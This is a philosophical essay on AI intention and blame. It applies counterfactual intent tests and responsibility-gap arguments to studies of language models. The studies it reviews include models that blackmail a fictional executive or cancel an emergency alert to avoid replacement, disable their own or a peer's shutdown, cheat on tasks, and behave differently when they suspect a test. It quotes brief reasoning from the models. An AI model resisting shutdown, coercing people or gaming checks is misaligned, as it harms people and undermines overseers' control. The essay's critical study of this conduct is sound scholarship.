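Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it a prompt, changed the prompt so that some outcome was already certain, and checked whether the meaning of its answer changed. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these demonstrations are now mainly of interest as early attempts at the method.

In one of them, a user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew a regular-strength aspirin if he wasn't allergic. They took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek medical help.

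In another experiment, researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if he had mentioned an apple. By the test, it intended him to say "banana" but not "apple". The researchers then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". In its written reasoning, it planned to get him to say "monkey" first, and it moved on to "banana" once he had. It therefore also intended him to say "monkey", as a means of getting him to say "banana".

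The banana example is the more convincing of the two, because the comparison with the apple shows that GPT-4 wasn't simply reacting to the mention of any fruit. In the ambulance example, the right medical advice may have changed. A model that aimed only to answer each question correctly might have recommended aspirin once the user no longer needed to call for help, without ever aiming to get the user to call.

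The third demonstration worked less well. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and GPT-4 did. The researchers then added a sentence in which the user said he already knew how to make C-4, and GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive, because it refused to translate the text once he already knew.

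Ward and colleagues read this in two ways. The first is that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive. They compare this with a story in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car through nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend to kill him then, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle. On this reading, GPT-4 likewise didn't intend to teach anyone to make C-4.

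Alternatively, GPT-4 may have recognised from the start that the instructions were for making an explosive. Its training had encouraged it to be both helpful and harmless, and the explicit mention of C-4 may have changed how it weighed the two. In that case, Ward and colleagues say, it may have intended to teach the user how to make the explosive.

The second conclusion doesn't seem to follow. GPT-4 could have known exactly what it was translating and still aimed only to produce a good translation, just as the bomber on the aircraft knows about the passengers but aims only at the money. The extra sentence was meant to guarantee one outcome, but on this reading it also changed the model's goals, so we can't compare its behaviour before and after. Similarly, if we told Bob that Alice's car was going to burn anyway, he might call off the fire because he expected the police to come. We would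 be wrong to conclude that he had wanted the car destroyed.

A better experiment would add a sentence that mentions C-4 without implying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 refused then too, the name of the explosive would explain the refusal, and we would learn nothing from the test about whether GPT-4 had wanted to teach him. A single sentence can easily change several things at once for a language model, so each experiment of this kind needs comparisons like the apple.

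Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 was roughly a robustly optimal agent because it adapted well to a wide range of tasks, but acknowledge that how far this is true of language models is unclear. The closest later evidence comes from Smolin and Wilder, who point out that people often define harmful behaviour by a model's intent, although researchers lack a systematic way to test whether such concepts apply to models. The strongest models in their experiments answered fairly consistently, which makes today's best models more plausible candidates for the test than GPT-4 was. But Smolin and Wilder didn't check whether the models changed course when an outcome was guaranteed, so they weren't testing intention in this sense.

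### Aims, side effects and malice

The test identifies the aims that give an agent sufficient reason to act, including the means it uses. This is close to direct intention in law. Further experiments can separate ends from means. For example, a man who shoots his wife for her life insurance would not have done so if he had been guaranteed the money while she was alive, but a man who wanted her death as an end in itself would still have shot her.

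The test leaves out oblique intention. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to a man who blows up his own plane in flight for the insurance. The payout is worth 100 to him, and if he doesn't plant the bomb he will go shopping, which is worth 1. The deaths of the passengers and crew have a negative value for him, which Ashton doesn't specify. Suppose it is −20, which makes planting the bomb worth 80. If these people were going to die anyway, going shopping would be worth −19, and he would still plant the bomb. If the payout were guaranteed, going shopping would be worth 101, so he would do that instead. He therefore intends to get the payout and doesn't intend anyone's death.

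Ashton fills this gap with a separate definition. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if the probability of that side effect is above some high threshold, either given the action alone or given that the action achieves its intended result. The second condition works like the Law Commission's test for unreliable bombs, so the owner obliquely intends the deaths even if his bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off.

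This definition doesn't use the agent's utility function, so it should be easier to apply to a machine. We would need to know what the machine predicted and that it was aiming at something, but not how much utility it assigned to the side effect. The definition also produces odd results. Since planting the bomb ensures that the owner won't go shopping, he obliquely intends not to go shopping. That result is harmless, but it shows that the definition is about what an agent foresees, whether or not anyone would care about it.

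None of these definitions requires the agent to feel anything. A killer who enjoys a death and one who coldly values it at 100 can have the same utility function, and then both will pass the test or both will fail it. Gervais and Nay (2026) would probably not see this as a defect. They argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent "has never been a simple report on inner mental states", and that lawyers use it to allocate blame and manage risk, often by inferring it or even treating it as a useful fiction. If they are right, a machine's lack of feelings is no reason for a court to reject the test. The court would still have to choose the alternative action and the description of the outcome, and either choice could decide the case.

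Malice is a more serious omission, because it can affect blame even when it doesn't affect what someone does. When the fire costs Bob 20, by the test he doesn't intend the loss of Alice's car, even though he has a grudge against her and enjoys watching it burn. Many people would think worse of him than of a Bob who was sorry about the car, but the test gives both the same intention, which is only to get the money.

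The test also fails to separate the plane owner who regrets the deaths from one who doesn't care about them, since neither intends them. To separate them, suppose each could blow up the plane while it stood empty on the ground and still collect the insurance, at an extra cost of 5. For the owner who counts the deaths as −20, this would be worth 95 instead of 80, so he would take the chance to spare the passengers. The other would get 95 instead of 100, so he would blow up the plane in flight and kill everyone on board to save 5.

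## Models that seem to want to survive: rival explanations of the same conduct

A plane owner who kills everyone on board to save 5 seems not to care about them, but only if we assume that he does what is best by his own standards. If he were very bad at getting what he wants, he might have been trying to save them. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test relies on the same assumption. So does anyone who infers that AI models want to survive because they blackmailed people or sabotaged a shutdown in recent experiments.

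### The robot and the two doors

Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between two doors, with an apple behind the left one and a pear behind the right. If it goes left nine times in ten, at least three explanations fit its behavior.

| Explanation | What the robot wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | The apple | It picks the right door for what it wants nine times in ten |
| Bad choices | The pear | It picks the wrong door for what it wants nine times in ten |
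| Reflex | Nothing | It turns left nine times in ten, whatever is behind the doors |

If we swap the fruit and the robot now goes right nine times in ten, it can't just have a reflex for turning left. But it may want apples, want pears and choose badly, or have a reflex that turns it towards apples. Each new experiment rules out some explanations, but at least one explanation of each kind always remains.

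Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the same is true of any behaviour. They were interested in programs that try to work out what people want by watching them. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which gives a number for how much the agent wants each outcome, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skills, mistakes and biases. If *π* is the behaviour, then

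*p*(*R*) = *π*

An observer sees what an agent does, but not what it wants or how it turns those wants into actions. Any set of wants could fit the same behavior, because we can always imagine a decision process that produces that behavior no matter what the agent wants. So even someone who could predict everything an agent will ever do couldn't tell from that alone what it wants.

The three explanations of the robot match three pairs of planner and reward function *R* in the proof. For a reflex, *R* is zero everywhere and the planner ignores it. For a desire, *R* is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. For bad choices, the reward function is −*R* and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same.

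Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help identify the right one. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states it. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds very little to the program. A reflex is about as simple as an explanation can be, while a realistic account of what a person wants and the mistakes she tends to make needs a longer program. They call these results only semi-formal, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in.

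An observer therefore has to assume something about what the agent wants or how well it chooses. People do this all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so we must share some of these assumptions. Jurors can reasonably apply them to a defendant, who is human like them, but it is less clear that they apply to a language model.

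We can reject the explanation that a capable model wants to be shut down but keeps failing to allow it, because a model that can write and test a working program is unlikely to fail at that every time. It is harder to rule out that the model resists shutdown by reflex. Language models learn from human writing, in which characters who face death usually try to stay alive, so a model might reproduce that pattern without wanting anything.

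### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 language models from several companies. The legal scholar Peter Salib describes it in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025). Each model handled email for an invented company and was usually given a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive called Kyle was about to replace the model with another system and was having an affair. Most of the time, the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

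The researchers varied two kinds of pressure, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's goal and the company's.

| Pressure on the model | Conduct the researchers counted | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and conflict | Blackmail | 79% to 96% of runs, across five models |
| Threat only | Blackmail | Less often than with both, but still at high rates |
| Conflict only | Leaking secret documents | 4% to 100% of runs, across 16 models |
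| Neither | Blackmail or leaking | No blackmail, and one leak in a hundred runs of one model |

Salib describes the rates in the version with only a threat as high, while a news report, *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, describes them as "lower, but still present". In the version with only a conflict, the company had changed direction and an apparent competitor asked for the company's plans. The researchers told the model that nobody would replace it for refusing and that leaking the plans would not improve its own position. A wish to survive therefore can't explain the leaks in that version.

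These rates don't show which kind of pressure was stronger, because the researchers counted blackmail in some versions and leaks in another. But the comparison with the last row shows that the models weren't causing harm at random. It also suggests that they had no general wish to hurt Kyle, since a model with that wish would have had just as much reason to threaten him when its own position was safe.

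As Fortune (2025) reported, the blackmail test left a model only two real options, to accept replacement or to attempt blackmail. In some versions, emails showed that Kyle's colleagues had already tried and failed to change his mind. Salib thinks many of the models would otherwise have tried persuasion first, so we can't infer from the rates how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. The lack of other options matters less to whether a model intended blackmail. An employee who blackmails his manager because it is the only way to keep his job still intends to blackmail her.

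The researchers also tried a more extreme scenario, in which Kyle was trapped in a room running out of oxygen and the model could cancel the emergency alert. On average, the models cancelled it in about 60% of runs, though Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

### What the models wrote about the harm

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and the researchers told the models that this text was private. In one run, GPT-4.5 planned to "leverage Kyle's sensitive personal situation" and weighed the risk of behaving unethically against the threat to its existence. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that cancelling the alert was "severe" but would guarantee that Kyle couldn't carry out the replacement, and then cancelled it.

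If we take these passages at face value, the models had the knowledge part of a guilty mind, because they recognised the harm and counted it as a disadvantage. They also chose the harm as a means, like the man who shoots his wife for her life insurance, so they fit direct intention better than the bomber on the aircraft does. What they intended depends on the scenario. A blackmailer needs his victim to be afraid, but he doesn't need to reveal the secret if the victim gives in. In the scenario with the alert, Kyle's death was the means of stopping the replacement. None of the passages Salib quotes expresses pleasure in hurting him.

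Salib argues that if a human extortionist had written the same things, any court would call it intent. He claims only that the models' conduct was purposeful "in the behaviorist sense of the word", not that they have "true" intentions.

The passages might not be an accurate record of why the models acted. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of such research by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, mentions experiments in which a model changed its answer because of a hint, often leaving the hint out of its reasoning. And if the models were just writing the next part of a story, the reasoning could be part of the story too, because a good writer can produce a villain's thoughts as easily as his emails. Salib accepts that the reasoning may be unreliable, but replies that the difference between the conditions would be striking even without it. His reply is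 a good argument that the threat and the conflict caused the conduct, but it doesn't show whether the models wanted to survive.

### An end, a means or a story

Even if the model chose harm in order to survive, it may have sought survival for the sake of another goal. Claude Opus 4 wrote that if Kyle went ahead, "I lose all ability to advance my mandate". The same reasoning would apply to almost any goal, since an agent usually can't achieve much after being shut down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in CleanTechnica (2025), expects models to have a "survival drive" for this reason unless developers try very hard to prevent it.

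But in some versions the model had no assigned goal and its replacement was a better system with the same goals, so surviving would not have helped it carry out its mandate. Perhaps these models wanted survival for its own sake. Or perhaps they didn't believe what they had read, as Claude Opus 4 suggested when it wrote that Kyle's assurance about the new system "cannot be verified". To tell these explanations apart, we would have to give the model an assurance it believed, and our main evidence of what it believed is its written reasoning.

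Anthropic's later research supports a different explanation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the company's safety training had covered ordinary conversations but not situations where the model takes actions of its own. When such a situation is unfamiliar, they say, the model treats the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and does what it would expect an AI in that story to do, an expectation it probably learned from science fiction.

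They tested this in two ways. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, although it still behaved badly quite often under its own name. They also trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well, and these models misbehaved less even though the stories weren't about blackmail. With a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's intended character, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

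The effect of the name is the better evidence. If the model wanted to go on existing, it is hard to see why the name the scenario gives it should matter. The effect of the stories is more ambiguous, because stories can also change what people want. A boy who grows up on tales of revenge may become vengeful, and we wouldn't say his desire for revenge is unreal because it came from stories. Kutasov and colleagues explain where the conduct came from, but a model could also have picked up a desire from fiction.

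Another of their results is evidence against the idea that the misconduct was a simple reflex. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests. This should have been a good way to remove a reflex, but the average rate of misconduct only fell from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma, worked equally well. So the misconduct seems to have depended on something general, such as the model's values or the character it was playing, rather than a fixed response to threats.

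For judging guilt, the explanation that a model was acting out a story may not rule out the explanation that it acted on a desire. As with the model playing a thief, it matters whether the model would stop once it learned that the victim was real. These experiments didn't test that, because every victim was fictional.

### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit group that studies AI risks, reported that some models prevented their own shutdown in an experiment that involved nothing like a drama about an unfaithful executive. Thorstad (2026) describes the experiment in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Researchers asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.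 OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

Palisade suggested that "survival behavior" could be one explanation for why models resist shutdown. According to a Guardian report quoted by Slashdot, models were more likely to resist if they were told that after a shutdown "you will never run again". A wish to survive could explain this, but a model that cared only about the maths problems would also have more reason to resist a permanent shutdown than a temporary one. So would a model continuing a story, since the warning raises the story's stakes.

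Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Neel Nanda, suggested that the models resisted because their instructions were ambiguous. The user had told them to finish the problems and also to allow the shutdown, without making clear which took priority. In the researchers' version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately complied with the shutdown only 7% of the time. When they warned it in advance that it must allow a shutdown, the figure rose to 84%. When they added that this took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, it rose to 100%. As Thorstad notes, clear instructions also removed the resistance in two other models, even when the researchers said they would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one.

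The DeepMind researchers also moved the shutdown request to after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. This is close to the behavioural test, with the finished task as the guaranteed outcome. A model that wanted to survive for its own sake should still have resisted. So in this setting, the models seem to have been trying to finish the problems.

Palisade replied that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation" because some resistance remained after its researchers had clarified the instructions, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Thorstad reports that an instruction to comply reduced resistance to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was 67% when it was told to comply even if this interfered with the task, and 2% when it was told to put shutdown above "literally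 any other instruction". Live Science, by contrast, reports that stricter instructions raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. The researchers tried putting the instructions in different parts of the prompt, which may account for the difference.

Palisade's preferred explanation is that some models learn in training to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully. Neither this explanation nor DeepMind's requires a wish to survive, so the two are closer than the dispute between them suggests. They differ over what the model got wrong. On DeepMind's account, it misjudged what the user wanted, like an employee with two conflicting memos. On Palisade's, it may have understood the order well enough but given it too little weight, which would be more blameworthy in a person. The results for o3 and GPT-5 fit DeepMind's account, but Grok 4's resistance after a fairly explicit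 instruction is easier to explain on Palisade's.

On either account, the models that disabled the shutdown probably intended to prevent it as a means of finishing the problems. An agent given conflicting instructions has an excuse for what it did, but it may still have done it intentionally.

Obedience also doesn't show that a model has no wish to survive. Thorstad describes telling his dog to drop something disgusting. The dog drops it, though it would still rather eat it. A model might similarly prefer to keep running but shut down when told to, because it cares more about following a clear order. Thorstad also argues, against the idea that almost any goal leads to resistance, that an agent may have other goals, such as respecting what people want, that outweigh the usefulness of staying on.

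### Protecting another model

Unfinished work is a less natural explanation when a model protects another model. Researchers at two University of California campuses reported in 2026 that models sometimes did this, and called it peer preservation. Fortune (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism after earlier positive interactions with it.

According to the same article, a Google DeepMind team found that models hardly ever schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goals. Dawn Song, whose team ran the peer preservation experiments, said her prompts contained no such language. So pressure to achieve a goal can't easily explain her results, though the models could still have been copying what people do for one another in their training texts.

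A second article in Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers considered that explanation too. They also suggested "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or something like solidarity among AIs. These explanations would lead to very different moral judgments. Someone who disables a machine because he thinks it is about to hurt a stranger has a decent motive, even if he is wrong about the danger. It is more worrying if he does it out of loyalty to his own side against everyone else.

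### The lesson from the chimpanzees

Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers have been too quick to see scheming in such conduct, and compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. This could have been a new name for the swan, or she could have been signing separately for the water and the bird. Enthusiastic researchers collected many stories like this, but didn't work out how often impressive combinations would turn up by chance.

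The psychologist Herb Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, in no particular order, begging for an orange. He may simply have learned that if he kept signing, somebody would eventually give him one.

Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in research on AI. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 decided to hire a human worker and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA. They point out that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and used it on the model's behalf. In a study of cheating at chess, researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, though the model may just have played badly.

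They also object that a frightening story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Suppose we tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. Nobody will be alarmed if it sometimes recommends one and sometimes the other. They think many shutdown experiments have the same structure, with one instruction to finish a task and another to stop.

The comparison works well for Palisade's first experiment, but less well for the blackmail study. Models that blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs weren't wavering between two instructions, and nobody had told them to threaten anyone. The study also had a control condition without the threat or the conflict, which Summerfield and colleagues say many studies lack. Their stronger complaint is that its designers closed off other ways of achieving the goal and put heavy pressure on the model. The designers may have prompted the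 result they were looking for, much as Nim's trainers did.

They don't deny that models could scheme, and they want better experiments because they take the danger seriously. They recommend that each experiment test a specific alternative explanation, and that researchers use words like "pretend" or "willing" carefully. For instance, a blackmail study could replace the threat to the model with an equally dramatic event unrelated to its survival. If the model blackmailed Kyle just as often, the threat of being replaced would not be the reason.

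### A pattern called "desperate"

Researchers have since looked inside a model for the causes of its behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and extracted a typical pattern for each emotion. They could then strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model was working and see whether its behaviour changed.

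In the blackmail scenario, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs, according to *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research. The pattern for "desperate" became much stronger as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and decided on blackmail, and faded when it went back to ordinary emails. Strengthening this pattern made blackmail more common, and strengthening the one for "calm" made it less common. The "desperate" pattern was therefore a cause of the blackmail.

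The researchers don't claim that the model felt desperate. The pattern also became active when the model read desperate emails from other characters, and they found no sign of a lasting mood. But a brief state can still matter for guilt, as it does when a man kills in a sudden rage.

It is harder to say whether the state is a motive. A desire to survive is directed at survival, while the "desperate" pattern can occur in any situation that the model associates with desperation, including a programming task it can't finish. The pattern might make the model care more about avoiding replacement, or it might make the model reason badly and overlook better options. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the first would be a change to the reward function and the second a change to the planner. Researchers therefore still face the problem of telling the two apart when they look inside the model, though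 they now have more evidence.

Some of that evidence suggests emotion patterns can affect what a model prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between two activities at a time. When they strengthened the "blissful" pattern as the model read about an activity, it chose that activity more often. Strengthening the "hostile" pattern had the opposite effect. These were stated choices between short descriptions, so we may not be able to infer much from them about what happens during a blackmail attempt.

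The results for anger look most like malice. A moderate increase in the "angry" pattern led to more blackmail. With a large increase, the model told the whole company about the affair, which hurt the executive but left the model with nothing to threaten him with. A blackmailer who wants only to keep his job has no reason to do that. The model may have come to treat the executive's humiliation as an end in itself, but the same conduct would also fit a model that had lost the ability to plan.

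These experiments also make a model's written reasoning weaker evidence of its motives. When researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern during programming tasks, the model cheated more, but in some cases its reasoning still looked calm and methodical. Someone who read only that reasoning would have missed one cause of the cheating.

### When the model may recognise the test

Salib reports that when Anthropic asked models to consider whether they were in a test, the models misbehaved less in the runs where they suspected one. This is some evidence against the view that they were only playing along with a story, since we would expect a model that recognised a fiction to play the villain more readily. But a model that suspects a test of its ethics can also easily guess which answer the testers want, and may behave well for that reason.

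In the shutdown experiments, by contrast, suspicion seems to have encouraged resistance. Gemini often considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle and the real challenge was to get round it. A model that resists for that reason is trying to do what it thinks the user wants.

Summerfield and colleagues warn against saying that a model "knows" it is in a test just because it can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations. A program that sorts indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. The warning is reasonable, but if a model's conduct depends on features that distinguish tests from ordinary use, its conduct in tests is a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere, whether or not it knows it is being tested.

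The problem is greater with newer models. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of its training research, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training came before the blackmail study, so that training couldn't have included reports of it, but later models' training may well have. Anthropic had also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the ones in the test, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone. In very different situations, though, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

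A model that now leaves Kyle alone may care more about not harming him than about its own survival. It may want to survive and realise that blackmail would count against it, or it may have learned to refuse in situations that look like this one. Good conduct is as hard to interpret as bad conduct because both can have several explanations.

If a model harmed someone in ordinary use, nobody would have designed the situation to tempt it, so the harm would be better evidence than harm in a test. Investigators with complete records could rerun the model without the threat to its survival and see whether it still caused the harm. But the rerun would be a test, and they would have to make sure the model couldn't tell that it was.

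## The autonomous weapon: whether blame requires ill will

Even if investigators could rerun a machine perfectly and prove what it knew and why it acted, they might still not know whether to blame it. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines a case in which those facts are clear. An AI system flying a military aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The system makes no targeting error, its orders are clear, and it knows what the bombs will do.

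Sparrow suggests several reasons the system might have. Perhaps guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or the deaths would frighten other soldiers. It might want to test its weapons, or to avenge robots that the enemy has destroyed. A human pilot who did the same thing would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that when the system does it, there may be nobody to try.

### Programmer, commander and machine

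Sparrow starts from the claim that somebody must be answerable for each death in war. He says that an army that kills people without anyone being answerable treats them "like vermin", and that the victims' relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, but he objects to a kind of weapon that would typically leave nobody responsible.

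Sparrow considers the programmers first. They are to blame if they were careless, but if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. He thinks blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

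Armies would rather hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this is fair as long as the weapon is merely unpredictable. But an autonomous weapon is supposed to choose its own targets, so the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it. The more the weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer for the choice.

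The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that we can blame something only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would punish it only if it suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy, and to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever suffer in this way. If one did, we would have to mourn it as we mourn a soldier, and armies would lose their main reason for replacing soldiers with machines.

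Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child of ten with a rifle makes his own decisions, so his commander doesn't fully control him, but he is too young to answer for what he does. Philosophers call this situation a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

### The people who ran the risk

One reply is that the officer is to blame because she knew the weapon might do something like this and sent it anyway. Sparrow answers that this would blame her for a decision she didn't control. But another agent's decision doesn't usually cancel the responsibility of someone who foresaw it. If a captain puts a soldier he knows to be murderous in charge of prisoners, and the soldier kills them, the captain shares the blame even though the decision was the soldier's. Likewise, an officer can be reckless about a massacre whether the risk comes from a soldier,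 a shell or a robot.

But the reply does not show that she is guilty of the massacre itself. She risked the soldiers' lives, but she never decided to kill them after they had surrendered. If the weapon had a long record of sparing prisoners more reliably than human pilots do, sending it may even have been reasonable, in which case she wasn't reckless either. So the gap is narrower than Sparrow suggests, but it remains, because a killing can look exactly like deliberate murder even though no human had a murderer's state of mind.

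Human supervision would narrow the gap further. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the Blog of the APA, describes weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves while a person watches and can call them off. A supervisor who saw the soldiers surrendering and did nothing would clearly be to blame. Sparrow expects armies to give up such supervision eventually, because battles will move too fast for human decisions and enemies will attack the communication links.

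Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that an officer could accept responsibility in advance, as a condition of holding a prestigious post. This partly answers the objection that blaming her is unfair, since she agreed to it. But she can only agree to bear the consequences. A minister who resigns over a fraud in his department takes responsibility in this sense, without anyone concluding that he committed the fraud.

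The army as a whole might also be to blame. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organised groups can be responsible for what they do, in addition to any responsibility their members have, and that recognising this could close some responsibility gaps. Suppose six departments each received one worrying test report about the weapon, and the army had no procedure for putting the reports together. No single person knew enough to stop the weapon's deployment, but the army could still be at fault for having no such procedure.

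None of these replies settles whether the machine deserves any blame. Sparrow's reason for ruling out blame is not very convincing, because blaming someone is different from punishing him. People blame murderers who died before anyone caught them. Sparrow could answer that a dead man was at least the kind of being that can suffer, but we would still need to know why the capacity to suffer matters to blame.

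### What blame responds to

In the influential paper *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson argues that resentment is a reaction to the attitude a person's conduct reveals. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt or malice, but you will probably resent it much less. We expect some goodwill from one another, and we resent ill will or indifference. Moral indignation is the same reaction on behalf of somebody else.

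On this view, an agent can be to blame for a harm it never wanted. The insurance bomber had no grudge against his passengers, but he is to blame because he cared so little about them that he let them die for money.

Strawson divides excuses into two kinds. When we say "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", we mean that the injury doesn't reveal a bad attitude, and we go on treating him as someone we could blame for other things. When we say "he's only a child" or "his mind has been systematically perverted", we stop expecting the usual goodwill from him, at least in part. We then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train him. We may fear or pity him, and may have to fight him, but we can't really quarrel with him.

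Strawson was writing about human beings, and he thought we couldn't give up resentment even if we wanted to. The experiments with the polluting robot found that people readily blame robots too. This doesn't show that robots deserve blame, because on Strawson's own account we can be wrong about whether an agent is one whose attitudes we should resent, much as people are wrong to get angry at a car that won't start.

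### Three weapons

Suppose three different weapons each bomb the surrendering soldiers.

The vengeful weapon attacks the soldiers because the enemy destroyed other robots in its squadron. If the soldiers ran, it would hunt them down. It has ill will if it really aims to harm them, and whether it can have that aim depends on what makes a machine's desire genuine.

The indifferent weapon is testing a new bomb on the road where the soldiers are standing. It knows they will die, though the test would work just as well on an empty road. On earlier missions it delayed its attacks so villagers could escape, although no rule required it to. People's lives can therefore affect what it does, but it gives these soldiers' lives no weight.

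The incapable weapon carries out the same test on the same road with the same knowledge. It has never held back to spare anyone, because it has no internal state that could make a death count against a plan. It avoids villages only when its map marks them as forbidden.

The records of this one bombing could be identical for the indifferent weapon and the incapable one. Ward and colleagues' test wouldn't distinguish them, since neither bombed the road to kill anyone, and in both cases the soldiers' lives have a value of zero. To tell them apart, we would have to look at what they did on other occasions or how they work inside.

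The difference matters because it makes sense to demand goodwill only from something that could show it. If a lifeguard sees a child drowning and keeps reading her magazine, we blame her even if she doesn't want the child to drown, because she could have cared enough to get up. A buoy floating next to the child shows no more concern than she does, but nobody blames it. If the incapable weapon is like the buoy, its lack of concern is a good reason to keep it away from people but not a moral fault.

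So blame does require that the agent be able to care about the people it might hurt, though it need not want to harm them. If it can't care, we can't infer anything about its attitude to them from the fact that it didn't.

A weapon incapable of ill will may still reveal somebody else's attitude. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, concludes that autonomous weapons remain ethically problematic even though the case for them is stronger than many critics admit. He later objects that they fail to convey respect for enemy soldiers, or even convey disrespect. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) argues that weapons we already accept are no different. A landmine has no respect for whoever steps on it. Any contempt in such a death belongs to the people who laid the mine, and we can blame them for it in the ordinary way.

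### Psychopaths

A man who cares about nobody seems worse than one who cares about most people, yet on this account his condition starts to look like an excuse if he is completely unable to care. Strawson accepts this consequence for someone "wholly lacking, as we say, in moral sense", whom he thinks we should regard as a problem to manage.

Psychopaths are the nearest human example. They may be highly intelligent and able to report what other people consider wrong, but they show little remorse or sympathy. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) cites the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that psychopaths aren't full moral agents because they don't respond to moral reasons as such and aren't responsible for being the way they are. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) replies that they may just be bad moral agents, who understand moral concepts and choose not to act on them. Semler adds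 that if they aren't moral agents, the cause might be their poor rational self-control rather than their lack of sympathy.

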